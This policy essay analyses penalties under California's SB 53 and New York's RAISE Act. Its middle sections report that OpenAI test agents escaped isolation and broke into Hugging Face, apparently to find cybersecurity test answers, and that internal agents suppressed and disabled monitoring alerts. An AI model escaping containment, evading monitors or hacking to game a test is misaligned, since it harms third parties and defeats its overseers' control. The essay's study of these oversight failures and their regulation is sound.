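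This answer works better for cybersecurity than for loss of control. A "critical" cybersecurity rating is at least an assessment of cyber risk, even if it does not use the promised scale. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so evaluations under it could not replace the missing tier. And if OpenAI says in the newer framework that it will assign tiers, it has still promised to do so, even if it calls the framework an explanation of existing practice.

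OpenAI has a better argument if it assigned the tiers privately. Forlini describes a commitment to assess and rate the models, not necessarily to publish the ratings. However, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the results of catastrophic-risk assessments also belong in the model's transparency report. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of Astra and left out the result, the report may be defective. If it did not assess that risk, it may have broken its framework.

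This accusation looks easier to prove than the February one, because anybody can check whether a system card contains a risk tier. The February dispute depends on an ambiguous condition and on internal judgments about a model's autonomy.

The sums are still small. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, or $2 million if a court treated the preview and the full version of GPT-5.6 as the same model. If every missing category counted separately, there would be twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million. A judge weighing severity might treat the missing tiers as a formality, but the state could reply that OpenAI omitted the loss-of-control rating from Astra's report only weeks after losing control of its agents.

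No SB 53 case had publicly followed this accusation either. The closest thing to an official response was a general statement by the California Attorney General's Office that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. The statement appeared in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which announced a subpoena in the state's investigation of the July break-in.

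Both accusations came from outsiders comparing public documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stronger rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Comparing documents can reveal a missing rating, but not whether a company skipped a test it claims to have run.

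### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Bonta's lawsuit, about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI said it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it.

Pho reported that the state had concluded the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. As a check on that conclusion, the table compares what is publicly known about the break-in with each of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

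| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | The agents broke into a platform that stores AI models | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, by models outside their developer's control | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
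| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents | No reported death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents got past OpenAI's controls | Whether they used deception, and whether it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk |

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models or applications. The intrusion was serious, but nobody has reported an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

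The deception category is harder to judge because it does not require any harm, though it does require that a model used deceptive techniques against its own developer. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet, but bypassing controls is not necessarily deceptive. An agent that disguised its activity or gave false answers to a monitoring system would be a clearer example of deception.

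The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, not whether they would deceive the company, so this exclusion might not apply. OpenAI could argue that a test of unrestricted hacking naturally encourages a model to evade its controls.

Finally, the way the model deceived its developer must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, which is far less serious than trying to cause mass death. But agents that break into a real company to do better on a test might attack something more dangerous for an equally trivial reason. The state's conclusion is easy to defend under the categories that require harm, but a reasonable official could have reached a different conclusion under the deception category.

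A later disclosure may fit the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the main remaining question would be whether it showed a greater catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one to the Office of Emergency Services.

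The narrow threshold came from the late amendments to SB 53. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the law's author, said after the break-in that failing to cover it was a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law. Ziosi writes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

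The state's conclusion rules out only a penalty for failing to report the break-in. By July, OpenAI had published a framework with a loss-of-control category. If OpenAI promised in that framework to isolate or monitor its models in a certain way and did not, it could owe a penalty even though the resulting incident was not reportable. It could also owe a penalty if it made a false statement about how it managed catastrophic risk.

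### The lawsuit of November 16

In September, Bonta announced an investigation of the break-in, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI for information. On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

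Much of the case depends on what OpenAI knew. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards when training and experimenting with its models. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including intrusions into foreign government databases of health information and into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

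The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state described what OpenAI handed over as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). At a press conference, Bonta complained that the company had not given details of dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

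SB 53 would not help much with this complaint. Refusing to answer investigators is not one of its four grounds for a penalty, and each of the 80 or more incidents would have to meet the same reporting threshold as the break-in.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the state's account. The state has not yet proved its allegations in court.

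### Is SB 53 part of the case?

Neither the complaint's caption nor the summary of the California Attorney General's Office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), mentions SB 53. Lansing's *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (2026) quotes a passage of the complaint that describes the suit as an action to enforce "California's consumer protection laws" and to end a public nuisance.

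The state could still be citing a breach of SB 53 to show an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The caption would still list that as an Unfair Competition Law claim, and it would bring only that law's smaller penalties. Nothing in the caption or the news reports on the remedies indicates that the state has requested SB 53's own penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### What each route could bring the state

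According to Xinhua, the state wants:

- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant
- repayment of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations
- court orders to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance

If the two defendants were both liable for a violation, they could together owe up to $5,000 for it. The state would need to prove 200 such violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. How easily it could do that depends on what the court counts as a violation.

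| If the court counts | Violations | Maximum for both defendants | Maximum SB 53 penalties needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | 0.4 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million | 3.5 |
| Each reader of a misleading statement, if 10,000 people read it | 10,000 | $50 million | 50 |
| Each reader, if 1 million people read it | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 5,000 |

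The last figure would surely face a constitutional challenge. Counting each agent separately is also doubtful, because a court might see a single failure by OpenAI to control a test rather than 700 separate business practices. The false statements are the most promising basis for a large penalty, given how California courts have counted deceptive messages.

An SB 53 case would probably involve far fewer violations. If the state proved that OpenAI had broken two commitments in its framework and made three false statements about catastrophic risk, the maximum penalty would be $5 million. SB 53 is therefore more useful than the RAISE Act for a handful of serious breaches.

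Repayment and surrendered profits have no fixed maximum per violation and could exceed the penalties under either law. The state would have to show which money or profits came from the alleged conduct. This may be easier for subscriptions that OpenAI sold with misleading assurances about safety than for experiments on its unreleased models.

The most important difference may be that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, which SB 53's penalty clause does not offer. A judge could, for example, require better isolation of test systems or constant monitoring. No California agency can simply suspend a dangerous AI test. Lansing contrasts this with driverless cars. In November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's vehicles off freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations.

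### Why the state may have avoided SB 53

Bonta has not publicly explained why he chose the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53, but the two laws cover different conduct. His central complaint is that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. To win under SB 53, the state would have to find a specific promise and prove that OpenAI broke it. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state argue more generally that the testing was unfair and the public assurances were misleading.

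Getting evidence may have been another obstacle. A company's internal records are often the best proof that it ignored its own framework, and the state says that OpenAI has withheld much of what investigators requested. Courts have also interpreted the Unfair Competition Law for decades, while no court is known to have interpreted SB 53's penalty clause, so a prosecutor with a prominent case has good reason to prefer the more familiar law.

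The choice is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI complied with SB 53. The state may have found no breach, found one it could not yet prove, or decided that a few million dollars was not worth litigating untested wording. The state might also add an SB 53 claim later, since the documents OpenAI has to produce in this lawsuit could show whether the company followed its framework.

The suit is stronger evidence of SB 53's limits in responding to accidents. In the first major case of a developer losing control of its agents, the law did not require a report, according to the state, and its penalty clause could not require the changes to OpenAI's testing that Bonta wanted. The Midas Project's two accusations are closer to what the clause covers, since they concern safeguards and ratings that OpenAI allegedly promised but did not provide. A case based on either would better test whether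 the penalty works.

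## Can a developer gain more by breaking the rules than it would pay?

A penalty can work even if no court ever imposes it, because companies may obey the law to avoid paying. The lack of an SB 53 case therefore does not settle whether the fines matter. Another way to judge them is to compare what a company could expect to pay for a violation with what it would gain. By that measure, the fines are probably large enough to make companies publish documents, but far too small to make a leading company delay a profitable model. A company can also avoid having to choose between a delay and a possible fine by promising less.

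### Becker's test

The usual test comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the likely punishment against the reward. Applied to a company that cares only about money, a fine deters a violation when

*p* × *F* > *G*

- *p* is the probability that the company ends up paying
- *F* is the fine it would then pay
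- *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule instead of obeying it

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it. A company with a one-in-four chance of paying $1 million has an expected penalty of $250,000. If it weighs only that penalty against the gain from breaking a rule, it would break any rule that costs more than $250,000 to follow. To deter it, the fine must be larger than the gain divided by the probability of paying (*G*/*p*).

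A state can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by fining them more. Investigators cost money and a bigger fine costs the state very little, so a state that rarely catches anyone can make up for it with heavy fines. SB 53 and the RAISE Act limit that option by capping fines. Even if California caught and fined every offender, the expected penalty could not exceed $1 million per violation. A company that gained $5 million from a single violation would still profit, unless it had to give up the money under another law.

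Some companies care about more than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. OpenAI Group PBC has the same legal form. Such a company might follow a rule that is expensive to follow, even if a company seeking only profit would break it. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

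### The maximums compared with revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion, a source told The Information (*OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the quarter in which it launched what its chief executive called "our first frontier model".

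The annual revenues in the table are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying each figure by four. The first row shows a company at the $500 million threshold.

| Company | Annual revenue | $1 million as a share | $3 million as a share | Time to take in $1 million | Time to take in $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | $0.5 billion | 0.2% | 0.6% | 17.5 hours | 53 hours |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 0.0025% | 0.0075% | 13 minutes | 39 minutes |
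| Anthropic | $68 billion | 0.0015% | 0.0044% | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Meta | $258 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0012% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Alphabet (Google) | $510 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0006% | 1 minute | 3 minutes |

The fines look even smaller against more recent revenue figures. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic put its own at about $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a year of subscriptions at the current monthly rate, so one strong month can inflate the result.

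Profit may be a better guide than revenue to what a company can afford. Alphabet's operating income was $40.58 billion in the quarter, or $1 million about every three minutes. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which a $1 million fine would have increased by less than 0.2%.

As a share of revenue, the same fine is about 136 times larger for the company at the threshold than for Anthropic. Anthropic would have to be fined about $136 million to lose the same share of its revenue.

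Under Becker's test, a fine has to exceed the gain from the violation, however rich the violator is. A rich driver still has a reason to put $2 in a parking meter if the fine is $50 and the street is checked every hour. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* warns that $1 million "may prove trivial" beside these companies' revenues and stock-market values. That is true of what they can afford, but whether they gain by breaking the rules depends on the duty, because the gain varies enormously between the duties in these laws.

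### Publishing a report is cheap

Large developers were already writing most of the required documents. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic later said much of its framework for complying with SB 53 had evolved from practices it had followed for years, including a policy on extreme risks dating from 2023.

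Suppose a transparency report takes five employees four weeks, and each costs the company $500,000 a year. Skipping the report saves about $190,000. If the company had a 50% chance of being fined, the break-even fine would be about $380,000, which is well within the maximum. Skipping the report would save the company money on average if a court imposed only $50,000, or if the fine were capped at $10,000, as the July 2025 draft of SB 53 proposed for a harmless late report.

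A $1 million fine may be enough to enforce this duty. According to a Stanford Law School article, laws of this kind rely on customers, investors and public pressure to discipline companies once the information is public. If that works, the fine only has to be large enough to make companies publish. The article also expresses doubt that it will work for frontier AI, noting that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 crash.

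Beyond the cost of writing it, a report that truthfully describes an alarming test result could also put off customers or investors. Under Anthropic's plans in November, its share sale would have raised up to about $64.4 billion, Ehsan reports. A company selling shares on that scale would gain about $64 million if leaving out such a result raised the price by 0.1%. SB 53's fine for one defective document would be tiny by comparison, though securities law might punish the omission much more heavily.

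Keeping incident reports confidential reduces what a company gains by hiding an accident from the state, because reporting it to the Office of Emergency Services does not automatically reveal it to customers. However, confidentiality also prevents outsiders from noticing when a report is missing.

Becker's test does not explain every violation. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of releasing models without the risk tiers it had promised to assign. Assigning a tier takes little work once a company has done the tests, so OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by skipping that step. If the accusation is right, carelessness is at least as likely an explanation as calculation, unless OpenAI also wanted to avoid the testing. A fine can also reduce carelessness, but only if it is large enough that managers assign someone to check compliance.

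### Delaying a release is expensive

A developer could gain much more than it would pay in penalties by breaking a promise to finish a test or strengthen a safeguard before releasing a model. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, about OpenAI's current rate, would have to delay a release by a week to keep its promise, and would lose 1% of that week's revenue as a result. The week's revenue is about $962 million, so the delay would cost about $9.6 million. That is nearly ten times California's maximum penalty for one violation, so the developer would come out ahead by breaking its promise even if it were certain to be caught.

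Penalties in California would exceed $9.6 million only after ten violations, each at the maximum. In New York, four violations could exceed that amount, with penalties totaling $10 million, if an earlier breach is enough to trigger the state's $3 million maximum. But a single early release might count as only one violation.

The 1% is an assumption, and the loss could be smaller. Some customers would buy a week later, and the company would save the cost of serving them in the meantime. If this offset half of the lost revenue, the gain from breaking the promise would fall to $4.8 million.

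The gain could also be much larger. A model that adds $1 billion a year to revenue brings in about $19 million a week, and falling behind rivals may cost more than the delay itself. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and attributes it partly to a period when the company's models were weaker in practice relative to competitors'. He also mentions customers' dislike of particular models, problems over data retention, and a possible seasonal dip, so nobody can say how much revenue a slightly better or earlier model would have added. But each percentage point of growth was worth about $116 million in the quarter.

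Withdrawing a released model or halting training can cost even more. If a framework required the $50 billion company to withdraw a model that produces a fifth of its revenue, a month's withdrawal would cost up to $833 million, and less if customers accepted an older model instead. A halt in training would leave computing capacity idle. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is about $1.5 billion a week if we assume they are spread evenly over ten years. Leaving a tenth of that capacity unused for one week would waste about $154 million, unless the company could use the chips for something else.

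The table shows the break-even fine for each example. A smaller fine would not deter a company that cared only about money.

| What the company avoids by breaking the rule | Gain | Break-even fine if it is certain to pay | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a transparency report | $190,000 | $190,000 | $380,000 | $1.9 million |
| A week's delay that loses 1% of the week's revenue | $9.6 million | $9.6 million | $19 million | $96 million |
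| A week's delay of a model worth $1 billion a year | $19 million | $19 million | $38 million | $192 million |
| A month's withdrawal of a model producing a fifth of revenue | $833 million | $833 million | $1.7 billion | $8.3 billion |

The fines deter smaller companies more effectively, because what a company gains by avoiding a delay grows with its revenue while the maximum fine stays the same. If a week's delay loses 1% of that week's revenue, a company at the $500 million threshold gains only about $96,000 by skipping it. A $1 million fine would deter that company if its chance of paying were more than about one in ten. In general, under the same assumption, a fine of *F* with a probability *p* of being paid deters only companies whose annual revenue is below 5,200 × *p* × *F*. If payment were certain, a $1 million fine would deter companies with revenue up to $5.2 billion, and a $3 million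 fine would deter those with revenue up to $15.6 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet are all well above both figures.

### The chance of having to pay

A company pays a penalty only if somebody notices the violation, the attorney general sues, and the state wins or settles, so the chance of paying is the product of the chances at each step. For example, if the chance is one in two that somebody notices, one in three that the attorney general then sues, and two in three that the state then wins or settles, the overall chance is one in nine. The expected penalty for a violation with a $1 million maximum would then be at most about $111,000. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the overall chance can be low even when the odds at each step are fairly good.

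A missing document is the easiest violation to notice, because anyone can see that a company has released a model and look for its transparency report. It is much harder to learn that a company skipped a promised test, misdescribed a result, or left an incident out of its reports to the state. SB 53 requires no outside audit and gives the state no power to check redactions. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the law "risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases".

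A year later, Ziosi was more hopeful about the same approach, in which government bodies have the power to verify companies' claims. But Ziosi's report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, which suggests that much of the verification system still has to be built.

According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company had publicly disclosed only about a third of the times it lost control of its agents during testing. If that is correct, a watchdog that relied on public information would have missed most of these incidents. They were not necessarily violations of SB 53, and one company's record cannot establish a general rate of detection.

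Employees are the most likely source of evidence about hidden violations because they know which tests the company ran. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but lawyers disagree about what an employee can win if the company retaliates anyway. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), relief is limited to court orders and legal fees, whereas Latham & Watkins also mentions damages. If the narrower reading is correct, an employee who loses a highly paid job may not recover the lost income under this law, and the company would pay less for retaliating.

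The public will learn little about how often employees come forward. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report on disclosures by covered employees, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that the information will be anonymized and aggregated. Readers will not be able to tell which company an employee reported.

Even a violation that outsiders spot may not lead to a lawsuit. Stanford Law School calls the attorney general's office a likely bottleneck. The Midas Project's February accusation had led to no public SB 53 case ten months later. Ten months is too short to conclude that the office will never act, but a company judging by experience so far would have little reason to worry about being sued.

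Delay weakens the threat further. If a company earns 10% a year on its money, a $1 million fine that it pays after three years of litigation costs it about $750,000 in today's terms.

The expected cost of a violation may include more than these fines, because a breach could also damage a company's reputation or provide evidence for a suit under another law. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. That is 18,000 times California's maximum penalty. State lawsuits can therefore cost a technology company enough to matter, but penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act would make up very little of such a sum.

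### Why vague promises are safer

Both laws penalize a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. A developer that firmly commits to outside testing can be penalized for skipping it, a risk that a rival with a vaguer framework avoids.

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can also withdraw an expensive promise by publishing an updated policy. For the developer facing a $9.6 million delay, rewriting the framework would be far cheaper than keeping the promise and safer than openly breaking it, although the developer would have to publish a justification.

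A maximum fine of $100 million would make it irrational for the company to break its promise in the $9.6 million example, at least if the chance of paying was above about one in ten. But the company could still change the promise instead of waiting a week, and a larger fine would give it more reason to avoid firm promises. To make the company wait, a law would need a minimum standard that the company could not rewrite.

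### Have companies weakened their frameworks?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defense relied on wording that it admitted was ambiguous, and a plainer promise would have weakened that defense. But the wording came from an older company policy, so it is not evidence that SB 53 made OpenAI more cautious.

The framework that OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirements committed the company to the risk tiers that the Midas Project later said were missing. A company that only wanted to avoid fines would be unlikely to add a promise that outsiders could check so easily.

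Anthropic also has a framework for SB 53 that is separate from its older policy. A company with two documents could put its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and its cautious ones in the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic's compliance framework does have substance, including a tiered system for evaluating dangerous capabilities and a description of how it protects model weights. Having two documents is therefore a reason to compare them, but it doesn't prove that either company is evading the law.

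Competition may do more than the fines to discourage expensive promises. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier model development on its own and thinks the whole industry would have to do it together. If this is right, the likely reason is that Anthropic would lose business to rivals, and a $1 million penalty is minor compared with that loss.

### The case for fining broken promises anyway

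Without a penalty, companies could write detailed promises that cost nothing to break. The public may learn more from a modest promise that the state can enforce than from an impressive one without enforcement, because the company has a reason to mean the enforceable one. An enforceable promise also gives safety staff an argument against managers who want to skip a test.

The fines may also be too small to make companies weaken their safety frameworks much. Suppose a company makes 20 firm commitments, has a 5% chance of breaking each one during the year, and has a one-in-four chance of paying $1 million for each breach. Its expected penalty is $250,000 a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue has little reason to rewrite its safety policy to save that amount. Its lawyers might still prefer vague wording, because an injured person could use a broken promise as evidence of negligence,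 but that risk comes mainly from other laws. If the fines are too small to affect what companies promise, they are also too small to make companies keep the expensive promises.

The laws also set some limits on vagueness. A company that wrote only "we take appropriate precautions" under each of the ten required topics would risk a penalty for a non-compliant document, especially in New York. If a company withdraws a material commitment, critics can compare the published versions.

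How much protection this gives depends on how strictly the states read the requirements. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. New York's DIGIT office could issue regulations requiring each framework to include specific tests, deadlines or conditions for release. That would make it harder for a company to escape a penalty through wording alone, though it could still choose conditions that cost very little to meet.

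## What does research on fines say about small penalties?

Small fines have improved behavior in some settings and made it worse in at least one. They seem to work best when a regulator visibly imposes them and the rule is cheap to follow. Companies often lose more from the reaction of customers and investors than from the fine, but studies of share prices suggest that this happens mainly when customers and investors are the victims. That is a problem for laws about catastrophic risk, because most victims of a catastrophe would be neither. The evidence comes from day-care centers, paper mills, employers and listed companies, so applying it to a few very large AI developers takes some guesswork.

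### A fine that increased lateness

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents who came late to collect their children from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centers, chosen at random, then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child whenever a parent was at least ten minutes late. These centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks. The other four never had one.

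| Average late arrivals per center each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centers that introduced a fine, and it did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, a parent who was often late could not be sure how the center would react, and might have feared losing the child's place. The fine gave parents reason to believe that a small charge was "the worst that can happen", and they still believed it after the fine ended.

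SB 53 could have a similar effect. Before the law, a company that broke a safety promise faced unpredictable consequences, including public anger and harsher legislation. Now the company knows that the law caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million.

The comparison is limited because parents paid the fine with their monthly bill, whereas the attorney general would have to accuse a developer in court of breaking the law. The developer could also face other lawsuits with worse consequences than the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a very large fine would have ended the lateness. In later survey experiments about day care and income tax, people said that a fine would make them break the rules less, so the Haifa result may not be typical.

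### Fines that reduced pollution

Companies reacted very differently in a study of 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills, *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005). The study used the mills' monthly reports on two common water pollutants between 1988 and 1996. Regulators imposed only 24 fines for exceeding the limits on these pollutants, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000.

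In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds at mills across the state. Most of the effect came from mills learning that the regulator had fined somebody, which alone reduced violations by about 64%. Any extra effect on the fined mill was too small to detect reliably. Managers did not know how strict their regulator was, so one fine changed what all of them expected. Formal warnings and orders that cost a mill no money had no detectable effect.

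The size of a fine mattered less than whether one was imposed. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by a further 0.11%. If that rate held for much bigger changes, a fine ten times as large would reduce violations by about 22%. On this evidence, the 90% cut in New York's maximums may matter less than whether the attorney general ever sues. But Shimshack and Ward cite research by Stafford that found violations of hazardous-waste rules declined after the maximum penalty rose.

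A first fine under SB 53 could have a similar effect on other developers. There are so few that every legal department would hear about it, and none of them yet knows how willing the attorney general is to sue. If the case convinced a developer that its own chance of paying $1 million had risen from one in ten to one in two, its expected penalty would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. That would be enough to make it write a $190,000 transparency report, but not to make it accept the $9.6 million release delay in the earlier example.

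There are three reasons to expect a weaker effect than at the mills:

- **Regulators could see the violations.** Mills had to report their pollution every month, inspectors visited about once a year, and employees who falsified reports risked prison. SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, and its penalty clause threatens only the company's money.
- **The study covered pollution, not paperwork.** It left out fines for reporting and paperwork errors, which resemble many of the violations in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.
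- **Most mills already complied.** Only a little over 2% were in violation in an average month. A rule that companies have a strong reason to break could be much harder to enforce with fines of this size.

Ninety-nine of the mills committed all 423 violations, an average of more than four each, so at least some were repeat offenders. A mill apparently learned little more from its own fine than from a neighbor's. An attorney general who fines one developer should therefore not assume that it will become more careful than its rivals.

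Larger companies may respond to enforcement differently from smaller ones. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005) examined air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990. Mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. Large companies can therefore still respond to enforcement, although even the largest paper companies of the 1980s were far smaller than Alphabet is today.

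### Small fines for failing to publish

New York City's Local Law 144 more closely resembles the AI laws' publication rules. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly audit of the tools for race and gender bias. Like SB 53, the law requires disclosure without setting a standard for the results. Job applicants cannot sue to enforce it, and the fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

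For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because an employer can decide that its software falls outside the law's definition, and outsiders usually cannot check.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

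At $1,500 a day, the fines can reach $547,500 a year. But an employer that publishes an unflattering audit may give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost far more. *Null Compliance* points out that this gives employers a strong incentive not to find out whether their tools are biased. A frontier developer has a similar incentive not to run a test that might produce alarming results, unless it has promised to run it.

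Frontier developers would find it harder to ignore a publication rule, because outsiders would notice a missing report on a famous model. The hiring law is a better guide to failures that outsiders cannot see, such as an unreported incident.

Before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, some European countries capped fines under privacy law at a couple of thousand euros, which *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes as inconsequential to many businesses. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. *GDPR* (2024), a study of workers who experienced the change, cites evidence that the threat of meaningful fines led companies to take privacy law seriously.

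Most GDPR fines are far below the maximum. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2025), the average fine from 2018 to 2024 was about €2.36 million, which is between New York's two maximums for AI developers. But the two largest fines, of €1.2 billion and €746 million, make up about a third of the €5.65 billion total. A large company has to worry about a fine of that size under the GDPR, even if it is unlikely, whereas SB 53 limits the penalty for a single violation to $1 million.

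*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) distinguishes between companies that break the law through ignorance and those that do so knowingly. Information may be enough to correct the former, but deterring the latter takes a serious penalty and a real chance of having to pay it. For a company with billions in profit, a fine of one million euros "isn't a dissuasive threat". Leading AI developers can afford good lawyers, so few of their violations are likely to come from ignorance of the law. Some may still come from carelessness, which even a modest fine could reduce.

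### When customers and investors add to the fine

A fine can also reveal something that makes people less willing to deal with a company. Economists estimate this reputational loss from the fall in the company's share price when the news comes out. They subtract the amounts that reflect legal penalties and, in accounting cases, the correction of an inflated price. The remainder is the future profit that investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer it worse terms.

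*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that US authorities had accused of misstating their accounts. The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the misconduct became known. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company. Lost reputation accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in value and legal penalties for about 9%.

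*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found almost no reputational loss when companies had broken environmental laws. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, share prices fell by an average of 1.69% on the first reports of an allegation. Fines and damages averaged $13.2 million where the amounts were known, and the cost of cleaning up or complying averaged $93.6 million. These legal costs were large enough to explain most of the shareholders' losses.

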